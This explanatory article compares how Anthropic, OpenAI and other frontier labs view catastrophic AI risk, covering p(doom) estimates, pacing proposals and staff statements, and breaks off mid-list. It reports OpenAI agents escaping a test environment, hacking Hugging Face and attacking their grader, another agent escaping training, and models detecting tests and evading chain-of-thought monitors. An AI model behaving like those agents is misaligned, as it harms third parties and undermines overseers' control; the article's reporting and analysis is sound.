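# How Frontier AI Companies Differ in Their Views on Catastrophic Risk

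## What does it mean for an AI company to hold a view on catastrophic risk?

Frontier AI companies train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Five of the best known are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and people at all five have spoken publicly about whether the technology could cause a catastrophe. Some think AI could plausibly kill everyone within ten years, while others have dismissed the fear as hysteria.

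Catastrophic risk, as the term is commonly used in this debate, is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Extinction risk is the narrower chance that AI leads to the death of all humans. Some writers draw finer distinctions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses "catastrophic" for harms that reach about a tenth of the world's population but from which humanity could recover, and "existential" for harms from which it never recovers. The broad sense is better for comparing companies because speakers often don't specify which kind of harm they mean.

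### The five companies

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in San Francisco in 2021. The company makes the Claude models, and one of its founders, Dario Amodei, is chief executive. It had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), and a special class of shares leaves control with seven cofounders. (An S-1 is the prospectus a company files before selling shares to the American public.) *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that if enough founders leave, control passes to the Long-Term Benefit Trust; until then, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The shares began trading on November 19, 2026, and briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion that day, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026).

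OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Sam Altman runs it, and it has about 4,500 employees. Since 2025 it has been a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It remains "technically under the control of a nonprofit" and is valued at $852 billion, according to O'Brien's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). Microsoft and the nonprofit each own a little under a quarter. In February 2026, Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank invested a combined $110 billion, which OpenAI announced in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). OpenAI's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Anthropic's was $16.8 billion for the same quarter, by Mowshowitz's account.

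Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and makes the Gemini models. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it four years later. Hassabis has led the laboratory for most of its existence. It employs several thousand people inside a corporation of well over 100,000, so a statement from "the leader" may come from Hassabis or from Sundar Pichai, who runs Google.

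Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and has tens of thousands of employees. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, is chief executive and holds a majority of the shareholder votes. AI research is one of several activities at Meta, and in 2025 Zuckerberg gathered much of it into a division named Meta Superintelligence Labs.

Elon Musk, who also helped found OpenAI, started xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, in 2023. Since February 2026 xAI has been part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which O'Brien reported had presented itself to investors as an AI-focused space company. SpaceX sold shares to the public that June at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, according to Nolan. Anyone looking for xAI's official position on risk therefore has to look partly in SpaceX's documents.

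### Leaders, official documents and safety staff

"What Anthropic thinks" can mean its leaders' statements, its official documents, or the opinions of its safety staff, whose main work is to prevent severe harm from AI. The difference between these is easy to see at Anthropic in autumn 2026.

A journalist could quote any of several statements as Anthropic's view on catastrophic risk. In September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a post accusing frontier companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all fields) under human control. About seven weeks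 later, the company filed its prospectus, which Nolan notes described both a coming "age of miracles" and "existential risks to society". Mowshowitz read the filing closely and found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and mostly presented alignment problems as ordinary engineering trouble. Amodei had told Axios a year earlier that there was a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

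A company's official documents are not equally good evidence of its views. Lawyers write a prospectus largely to protect the company from lawsuits, and the risk factors in this one fill about 94 pages. Whether it lists a danger, and how briefly it discusses that danger, is therefore weak evidence of how much anyone at the company worries about it. Mowshowitz thinks disaster is more likely than not, which predisposes him to find the tone too reassuring. Other official documents carry more weight because they commit the company to something. The main example is the safety framework, a company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them.

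Leaders speak to investors, legislators and possible recruits, often all at once. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, an essay from late 2024, describes how both Altman and Amodei sounded more optimistic as their companies grew. The essay attributes this mostly to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, though it allows that the two may simply have changed their minds. It also guesses that what the founders said a decade ago was close to what they believed at the time. The one insider it quotes in support, who calls the leaders' worry "quite a genuine concern" in most cases, is anonymous. The essay has a better argument against the theory that talk of extinction is a sales technique. If such talk sold products, the heads of Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia should have taken it up too, but they had mostly dismissed it.

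Safety staff have less reason to reassure shareholders, but those who choose to post publicly may not be typical. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", but it isn't clear how many of Anthropic's 5,300 people "we" includes. Anthropic itself distinguishes its employees' convictions from its own conduct. Nolan found a warning to investors that staff who joined for the safety mission might lose motivation or leave if they came to feel the company wasn't living up to it.

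### The parts of a view

A view of catastrophic risk has at least four parts: how likely a catastrophe is, which route to it is most worrying, how solvable the problem is, and what should be done. A person's answer on one part is a surprisingly poor predictor of their answers on the others.

The routes to catastrophe include misuse, loss of control, and concentration of power. Misuse means people using AI to do great harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks, while the system works as its makers built it. Loss of control means AI systems acting against human wishes in ways people can no longer stop or correct. Grey and Segerie trace it to misalignment, where a system pursues goals other than the ones people meant to give it, so harm can follow even when everyone involved has good intentions. They class the concentration of power as a "systemic" risk. A few companies or governments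 could gain capabilities that nobody else can check, even if every AI system works as intended. Grey and Segerie acknowledge that these categories overlap. For example, a government that deliberately used AI to seize power would also be misusing it.

The remedy a person favors depends a good deal on which route to catastrophe they fear. Obsolete describes a spectrum that runs from racing China to build human-level AI first to stopping AI development altogether, and argues that people's places on it depend heavily on how they weigh misuse against loss of control. The essay's example is Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who has called AI an existential risk, by which he mainly meant misuse, and wants the United States to go faster. His position is consistent, since having the better tool first helps against a bad actor with a powerful one, but winning the race gains nothing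 if the danger is the AI itself.

The question of solvability is mostly a question about alignment, the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, set a higher bar and ask that the system's goals be compatible with the long-run flourishing of humankind. A system could clear the first bar and fail the second if its developers intended something bad. The two economists collect several reasons to expect difficulty:

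- High intelligence can go with any goal at all, so a cleverer system will not become a kinder one by default.
- Almost any open-ended goal gives a system reason to preserve itself and to acquire resources.
- People can't state exactly what they value, and the stand-ins they can measure, such as GDP, come apart from the real thing under heavy optimisation.
- Training can leave a system with goals other than the ones its developers specified.
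- Once a system has taken control, there is no second attempt.

These arguments are theoretical, and the last one is important because if weaker systems show the same faults that stronger ones will have, developers can find the faults early and learn to fix them. Grey and Segerie describe the case in which they can't, called the "treacherous turn", where a system seems aligned during training and shows different priorities only once it is capable enough. Researchers who agree about the results of every experiment so far can still disagree about which of these situations they are in.

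Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their successors, makes that disagreement more consequential. It may speed up progress and leave people less time to notice that something has gone wrong. Axios lists it as the "nightmare scenario" of people who worry about AI. Mowshowitz reads it as the core of Anthropic's business plan, because the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals without it. Both descriptions can be right, and which one a person finds more fitting depends on whether they expect alignment to keep up with AI progress.

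The last part of a view is the remedy, and people who agree on the odds can act in opposite ways. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped to found the field, has put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% to 20%. Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. In 2023 Hinton resigned from Google to speak freely about the danger, and Musk founded a company to build the technology. Coxon and Hubinger are a closer comparison because both worked at Anthropic and said the danger is real, though they have not given matching estimates. Coxon quit, while Hubinger still leads a team there.

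### What p(doom) measures

People in the field often summarize their view as p(doom), the probability they give to AI leading to disaster. The term started as half-joking shorthand on internet forums about rationality and spread to newspapers in 2023. It has no agreed definition. Growiec and Prettner say that it typically refers to human extinction within the twenty-first century, but many of the figures people cite refer to something else.

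These estimates refer to different events. Amodei's 25% was for things going "really, really badly", and Hubinger's figure of more than 10% was for human extinction. Extinction is only one of the ways things could go really badly, so the two could hold the same beliefs and still give different numbers. One person's estimates can also vary widely depending on the event. In 2023, Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who has since joined its board, gave about 50% to humanity having irreversibly damaged its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and about 20% to an AI takeover.

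Estimates of catastrophic risk also can't be ranked unless they state the period they cover. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the chance of extinction, or of similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, within a hundred years. The mean answer was 14.4% and the median 5%, which suggests that a minority with very high figures pulled the average up. The mean looks slightly higher than Hubinger's "over 10%", but Hubinger was speaking of a single decade. Spread evenly over a century, a 14.4% risk comes to about 1.5% per decade. The risk need not be evenly spread, though, and many expect it to be concentrated around the arrival of superintelligence.

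The least visible difference is the condition. Some people give the chance of disaster overall, and others give the chance of disaster *if* superintelligence is built. Growiec and Prettner write the second as p(doom|TAI), where TAI stands for transformative AI, a system able to do every economically valuable task better than people. If one sets aside disasters that AI could cause without getting that far, the two are related like this:

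p(doom) = p(TAI) × p(doom|TAI)

Suppose one researcher is 90% sure that such a system will arrive within the period in question and thinks it would end in disaster 11% of the time. A second gives its arrival only a 20% chance but expects disaster in half of the cases where it does arrive. Both will report a p(doom) of about 10%, but the first thinks alignment will probably work out, while the second's estimate is low only because the system seems unlikely to arrive in that period. If it does arrive, the second researcher's estimate rises to 50% and the first's only to 11%. In a more recent warning quoted by Axios, Christiano expects people to lose control of superintelligence for good if it arrives and alignment is no sturdier by then. This can't be turned into an overall probability without knowing how likely Christiano thinks each of those conditions is.

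Even when a probability estimate specifies the event, the deadline and the condition, it may be unclear whose judgement it expresses. Hinton has said that his purely personal estimate would be above 50%, and that his familiar figure of 10% to 20% takes other people's opinions into account. According to Axios, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside an AI lab, while the public hears something like the failure rate of an aircraft. Some critics see the numbers as a way for people to show that they belong among those who take the subject seriously.

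The estimates are still informative when they differ widely. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has put the risk below 0.01%, and the thousandfold gap between his estimate and Hubinger's is too large to be explained by differing definitions. A change in one person's answer to the same question is also informative. But a difference like that between 10% and 25% is not a sound basis for ranking people or companies.

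The single-bloc view is one claim that depends on comparisons of this kind. According to this view, the safety staff of all the frontier companies form one group that is more optimistic about catastrophic risk than outside critics are. If this is correct, the main disagreement is between people who work at these companies and people who don't, and you can't tell much about how worried a safety researcher is from which company employs them.

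## What do Anthropic's leaders and safety researchers believe?

Anthropic does not fit easily with the view that AI companies form a single bloc. Its chief executive has warned of catastrophe for years, and the head of one of its safety teams has publicly estimated a chance of extinction close to the estimate of Geoffrey Hinton, who is outside the industry. Most of the Anthropic staff who have spoken about the danger agree that it is real, but they disagree about how likely people are to avert it and whether a company that believes in it should be building the technology.

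### The scenarios of 2023

In March 2023 Anthropic explained why it existed in *Core Views on AI Safety*, which gave no probability of catastrophe. The company argued that nobody knew how difficult alignment would be, so it had to prepare for a range of scenarios. In the easiest, existing techniques, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, would be nearly enough, and the main dangers would be misuse and social disruption. In the intermediate scenarios, catastrophe would be a real possibility, but a large scientific effort could prevent it. In the hardest, alignment would be close to impossible and nobody should build very advanced AI.

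The company planned to act differently in each scenario. If the evidence pointed to the worst one, Anthropic's job would be to show that safety techniques couldn't prevent disaster and to persuade the world's institutions to stop the development of dangerous AI. It warned that signs of this scenario might be sudden and hard to spot, and said it should assume it could be in that scenario until it had good evidence otherwise. So when an Anthropic researcher says today that nobody knows how to align superintelligence, that is consistent with the company's early views. But in 2023, the company expected to have more time to find out which scenario it was in.

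### Amodei's estimate and the January 2026 essay

Dario Amodei's estimate of catastrophic risk has changed little. In a 2023 podcast interview, he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization at 10% to 25%. In September 2025, he told Axios there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which is the top of his earlier range.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay from January 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". He said he didn't mean to convey certainty or even likelihood, and that AI might advance more slowly than he expected or the risks might never materialize. The title refers to a rite of passage that humanity has to get through, and Amodei wrote that he deeply believes it can.

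Amodei often invokes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Quartz explains as millions of AI systems, smarter than Nobel laureates, coordinating with one another at machine speed. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his warnings about attacks that kill millions of people and about authoritarian governments, China's above all. He listed AI companies next, because they control the datacenters and the expertise and can influence enormous numbers of users. He admitted that this was "somewhat awkward" for someone in his job to say. Because many of his worries involve people misusing AI or seizing power with it, his 25% is probably a good deal higher than his estimate for loss of control alone.

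On loss of control, he rejected both the idea that AI systems will simply do what developers train them to do and the classic argument that a powerful AI will almost inevitably seek power because power helps with nearly any goal. He thought the second argument depends on the unstated assumption that an AI pursues one narrow goal with perfect consistency, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that real models are psychologically much messier. He thought models could still become dangerous in odder ways, such as taking a moral idea to an extreme or imitating the rebellious machines in the science fiction they learned from.

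People who accept the classic argument were unconvinced. In a comment on *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that what Amodei calls a "hidden assumption" is a carefully argued conclusion. The reader added that an AI could have mathematically complex goals and still behave like a "ruthless sociopath". Amodei's evidence comes from present models, while his critics are mostly concerned with much more capable ones, so experiments on today's systems won't easily settle the disagreement.

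### The plan to slow down

In a January essay, Amodei called the idea of stopping, or even substantially slowing, the technology "fundamentally untenable", because the recipe for powerful AI was too simple and authoritarian governments would carry on if democracies stopped. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought the essay's remedies more valuable than its warnings, but they didn't include a general slowdown.

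Amodei's position moved over the following months. In a June essay he worried that early policy measures were at least a year behind AI's progress, and Anthropic released a proposal for laws on testing frontier models. The company still declined to call for a pause by one lab alone, which it thought would only change who led the field. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic would consider a slowdown credible only if several well-funded labs in several countries stopped on the same terms and each could verify that the others had stopped.

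Then, on September 12, Amodei called outright for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), giving two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The second was a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that graded them. They did little damage, but Amodei feared that in six to 12 months a swarm with the same faults and greater abilities could take over the entire internet.

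He was careful to say that "pacing" doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders would confirm that they had. The plan has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess both finished models and the way the company trains them. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. According to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026), it offered the evaluators desks, badges and company laptops.
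2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competitors who agree to hold back may be breaking antitrust law, so the US government might have to issue waivers.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

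The first step is meant to make the other two possible, because a promise to slow down is worth little if rivals can't tell whether a company is keeping it. Amodei took the idea from banking, where regulators sometimes station supervisors inside a bank.

Amodei also tried to answer an old objection to slowing down, that nobody knew what to do with the extra time. He thinks the objection was right in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive or manipulate anyone effectively, and studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to advance alignment. This works only if the faults of present models resemble those of later ones. Much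 of the research would fail if there were a "treacherous turn", in which a model behaves well until it is powerful enough to act against its developers.

In November, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that the law require companies to assess risks, undergo testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and provide for pacing the frontier as a whole. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. In 2023, the company had said roughly the same about its worst scenario.

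The November essay also makes the 25% harder to interpret. In it, Amodei rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and writes that the right choices can make the risks very small. The two claims are compatible if the 25% is partly a forecast of how well companies and governments will choose. On that reading, it reflects how much he trusts the people involved to do alignment properly more than how hard he thinks alignment is.

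One objection to the plan is that an interested party wrote it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but questioned whether the AI industry should police itself and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. This objection is stronger against the first step, in which Anthropic chose to admit evaluators and negotiated the terms, than against the other two, which would need government support. The November outline asks for laws, which partly concedes the point. The third step also faces a difficulty Amodei raised in January, when he said he couldn't see how anyone would persuade authoritarian governments to stop. By September he had a stronger reason to try, but no new way to make them comply.

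### Clark and Kaplan

Amodei's cofounders Jack Clark and Jared Kaplan broadly share his outlook, though with different emphases. All three signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement that asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would be needed to pace AI development deliberately.

Clark, Anthropic's head of public benefit, is preoccupied with whether people can still follow what is happening. He wrote in his newsletter that the world is in the early stages of "the singularity", which he defines as a period when science and technology advance faster than humans can make sense of them. His example was a proof in quantum computing theory that an AI system completed on the third day of a run. On this definition, society could lose control of AI development even if every model behaved well. Clark described the July statement under the heading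 "After the warning shots come the pleas", which suggests he thinks the first warnings have already come.

Kaplan, the chief science officer, focuses on the decision whether to let AI systems train their own successors. He told the Guardian in December 2025 that humanity would have to make it at some point between 2027 and 2030. He was optimistic about aligning systems up to about human level, but much less sure what would happen once such a system began designing one smarter than itself. Amodei's timetable was, if anything, shorter. In a line from his January essay quoted by the computing specialist Glenn Lockwood, he wrote that AI able to build its successors fully autonomously was perhaps one to two years away.

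### Coxon's resignation and the replies

Four days before Amodei published his slowdown plan, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a long post on X. Coxon was 27 and had spent about three years in AI research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes him as a pretraining researcher. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from vast amounts of data, so Coxon worked on making models more capable and was not one of the company's safety staff.

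His most widely repeated claim was that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" the technology could wipe out humanity before the decade is over, though he gave no probability. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reported him saying that this was not a marketing stunt, and that many executives and senior researchers try to sound sensible to the press but express fear in private.

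Coxon also criticized his two employers for different reasons. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that neither was acting responsibly. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". In his view, Anthropic's staff understood the stakes well but raced anyway because they believed no rival would be as careful. The Next Web stresses that Coxon didn't call either company's safety work fake. He thought it was inadequate given the pressure on it, and that private companies shouldn't decide on their own whether to develop such a technology.

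In an interview the next day, he said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. But he worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners, and that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped people justify pressing on. He also said that models now routinely detect when researchers are testing them.

According to Axios' *Scoop*, Anthropic employees must work there for six months before they own any of their shares, and Coxon left after four. He kept his equity in OpenAI. It is therefore hard to argue that he was talking up Anthropic's value for his own benefit, and he was probably sincere. His claim about what executives say in private is harder to assess, because he named nobody and had only four months to get to know the company's leadership.

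Two of his colleagues publicly agreed with much of it. Evan Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct, and gave his estimate of more than 10% in the same reply. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet and was "not clearly on track to" solve alignment for superintelligence. The estimate was his own, not a company forecast. Still, Hubinger leads the team assigned to the problem, and he was admitting to a lack of progress in his own field, which people rarely do just to make an impression.

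Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, also posted in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly in the next few years. According to Nolan, Marks thinks that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

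Marks added that, in general, more senior employees are more concerned. This was his impression, and he gave no figures. If he is right, senior people may be more concerned because they see more of the unreleased models and understand them better. Alternatively, the people who joined when Anthropic was small may have done so because they were already worried, and have since risen to the top. In that case, the pattern would reflect early recruitment and give outsiders no extra reason to think the danger is real. Either way, it counts against the idea that Anthropic's leaders are more optimistic than its safety researchers.

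The same week, Joe Benton, who had worked on an Anthropic safety team, published an account of why he had left. ABC News quotes his warning that humanity "may not survive this transition". Benton thought many safety researchers want to do right by the world and feel trapped, because if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that scientists at OpenAI also backed Coxon's warning, and that a Pentagon official dismissed it as a "doom loop".

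### The less alarmed staff

Some staff left comments when they signed the July pacing statement, and these show a wider range of opinion than the replies to Coxon. A GitHub user saved a copy of the comments in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026).

Jeremy Hadfield, a member of technical staff, wrote that the pace of AI development was not yet dangerous. Hadfield signed because faster AI research over the next couple of years could make it dangerous, and because having the option to slow down would be good. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining, reported that models were doing more of the team's work every month and said that a rapid acceleration "might be dangerous for society". Alex Cloud was optimistic that a solution exists but couldn't see how competition between companies would produce it. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team, was more worried. Perez wrote that safety teams already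 have to sprint every few months to prevent new risks and will at some point hit problems that need more time.

Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager in operations, took the strongest position. She argued that companies are trying to build things smarter than humans, that nobody knows how to keep such things under control, and that building them is therefore "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do".

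Hadfield and Edwards-Appell signed the same text, so it's hard to tell from a signature alone how worried someone is. The comments also probably leave out the least worried staff, because only people who wanted a way to slow AI down had reason to sign. Hadfield is relaxed compared with other signers, but still expects that the pace of AI development could become dangerous soon.

### How the official risk rating can be low

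Anthropic's official risk reports are much less alarming than Hubinger's post. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) concluded that the company's deployed models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Hubinger was one of the report's two internal reviewers.

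Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers the period up to July 15. It separately assesses misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", though it noted that the evidence could still plausibly support the older rating. The assessment included a model that Anthropic was using only internally and that was slightly more capable overall than its Mythos 5 model.

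The low rating in July doesn't contradict Hubinger's 10% chance of extinction within a decade, because the report covers only the models Anthropic had in mid-2026. Hubinger's figure covers ten years of future systems, including superintelligence and systems built by other developers. If the 10% were spread evenly over the decade, the risk would be about 1% a year starting now, which would be hard to call low. Hubinger evidently expects most of it to come later. In a November 2025 essay, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he wrote that current models are mostly quite well aligned, and that the hardest parts of the problem, such as supervising systems smarter than their supervisors, had yet to arrive.

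METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has examined several of these reports from outside. In May 2026 it published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report (METR, 2026). In October it published a review of the August report's claim that the risk from misalignment was low.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic's low rating was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". This makes the rating easier to reconcile with Hubinger's pessimism, because Anthropic's models will lose the protection of limited capability as they improve. If safeguards and alignment haven't improved by then, METR's reasoning wouldn't support a low rating for the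 next generation of models.

METR also wasn't confident that a higher level of risk would have been detected. Anthropic had shown it examples missing from the public version of the report, and these examples led METR to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

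## What do OpenAI's leaders and safety researchers believe?

Amodei's estimate of the risk has barely changed since 2023, but Sam Altman's public position softened considerably and then partly hardened again. In 2015 Altman called superhuman AI a threat to human survival. By 2025 he and OpenAI sounded much calmer, but by the end of 2026 he was asking for limits on how intelligent AI systems may become. Others at OpenAI go further. Its chief scientist thinks no company can responsibly keep developing AI at full speed for much longer, and a board member has estimated about a 10% chance of an AI takeover within a year.

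### Altman from 2015 to June 2026

In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI launched, Altman wrote on his personal blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thought a machine could wipe people out without being evil, by pursuing some other goal with little regard for them. This is the classic fear of loss of control. OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* defends nonprofit control of the company and quotes Altman explaining in 2017 that the founders never wanted to make decisions "to benefit shareholders".

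In 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its then chief scientist Ilya Sutskever wrote that superintelligence would be more powerful than any earlier technology. The Decoder reported that they wanted the public to set limits on it democratically. In 2024, after OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team and one of the team's leaders left for Anthropic, Altman and Brockman promised to keep strengthening the company's safety work "to match the stakes of each new model", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024).

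The tone in 2025 was milder. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) opens with the Turing test, which checks whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. The company wrote that AI had passed the popular version of the test, and that people had got some great new products while daily life went on much as before. In *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), Altman similarly wrote that OpenAI had once been nervous about releasing GPT-2, an early language model, and that he now considered that worry misplaced. The company learned from this to use "iterative deployment", which means releasing each new level of capability so that society can get used to it before the next one arrives.

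This is a reasonable basis for worrying less, since people whose warnings keep proving false should lower their estimate of the risk. But GPT-2 could barely write a coherent page, and society's ability to cope with it and the chatbots that followed is weak evidence about systems that can act on their own. Altman seems to recognize this, because the same document says there will be periods when OpenAI and others have to solve serious alignment problems before going further.

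Altman was more specific by June, when he and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for an international organization that could coordinate the leading AI projects and slow frontier development when necessary, so that safety work could keep up (*Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki, 2026). They wrote that automating everything would be dangerous. Yet the first of the three goals they set for OpenAI was to build an automated AI researcher, and they thought AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. They justified this goal on safety grounds, because alignment is itself a hard research problem and they believed human researchers would need AI's help to make enough progress on it.

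### Fear of AI in too few hands

Altman worries at least as much about who will control AI as about whether anyone can control it. In April he wrote that future power would belong either to a handful of companies controlling superintelligence or, in a decentralized way, to people, and that the second was much better. The June plan repeats the point several times and treats a broad distribution of power as a form of safety.

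SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears* (2026) reports that in an August podcast interview, Altman again worried about a few companies or people controlling AI and leaving everyone else without a say. TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* presented the remarks as a reference to Amodei. On that interpretation, Altman was warning that fear of AI can become an argument for reserving it for the few companies that consider themselves careful enough.

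Amodei shares some of this concern, but he and Altman recommend different responses. Giving as many people as possible access to AI helps if the main danger is a monopoly, but it does little good and may do harm if the main danger is an AI system that nobody can control. Altman fears both. According to TechRadar, he also spoke in August about AI acting autonomously and escaping human control. Holding both fears makes his position harder to classify and gives him a principled reason to object to some safety measures. His view also suits the commercial interests of OpenAI, which has more than a billion weekly users.

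### The July incident and the turn to pacing

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had left a test environment and carried out the Hugging Face hack that later alarmed Amodei. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

Altman said on a podcast that it was the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally". Reports differ on how much work he stopped. Semafor wrote that OpenAI had ended training of the model involved, while Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that it had paused parts of its frontier development. Nolan quotes the company as saying that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, an unreleased research prototype.

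*Pacing the Frontier*, the statement that Pachocki signed along with Amodei, Clark and Kaplan, came out a week after the disclosure. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording and that he had discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. His reason, he said on another podcast, was that society might need time to "harden" against new levels of capability. This was also the reasoning behind iterative deployment, but he now doubted that society could adapt as fast as the companies were moving.

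In September he became more definite. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports his view that AI progress would stay rapid but should be slower than it could be, because safeguards such as monitoring have real downsides, and that pacing would be well worth them. He also said that competitive pressure on America could not justify recklessness. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that the company would support international methods for deciding when development should slow or stop, even if that meant giving up more capable models. OpenAI also committed to admitting outside evaluators on the terms Amodei had proposed.

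The same month, another AI agent got out of a training environment. OpenAI has since said it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in response, "at a real competitive cost".

### Pachocki's *An Alien Mind*

Pachocki has given the most thorough account of why someone at the top of OpenAI wants to slow down. In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), published on September 6, he wrote that, based on OpenAI's internal results, he strongly expected that progress could continue at its present speed into recursive self-improvement. He was concerned that nobody was prepared for this.

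Most of the essay is about alignment and how to check for it. Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment, where an AI system tries to do what someone has asked, from value alignment, where it holds sound principles and applies them sensibly when its instructions are unclear or its situation is new. He is mainly concerned with value alignment, because smarter systems will keep meeting situations their training never covered.

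Developers have two main ways to train for it, and he finds weaknesses in both. One is to reward a model for behaving well. This works in the average case but depends on how the model extends those lessons to new situations. The agents in the July incident, for example, followed a rule against manipulating people but broke the spirit of other rules they had learned elsewhere. The other way is to train the model on examples of good character. If developers then train it hard on very difficult tasks, it may learn to bend its well-meaning thoughts toward whatever achieves the goal, much as people rationalize.

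Since no theory predicts how a model will generalize, Pachocki thinks the ability to check is arguably more important than the training methods themselves. OpenAI's main bet has been chain-of-thought monitoring. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. If developers reward only the result and never the steps, the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in them, and a monitor can read them. Pachocki reported that OpenAI can rely on this less and less, and gave three reasons:

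- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, so the protected area is shrinking.
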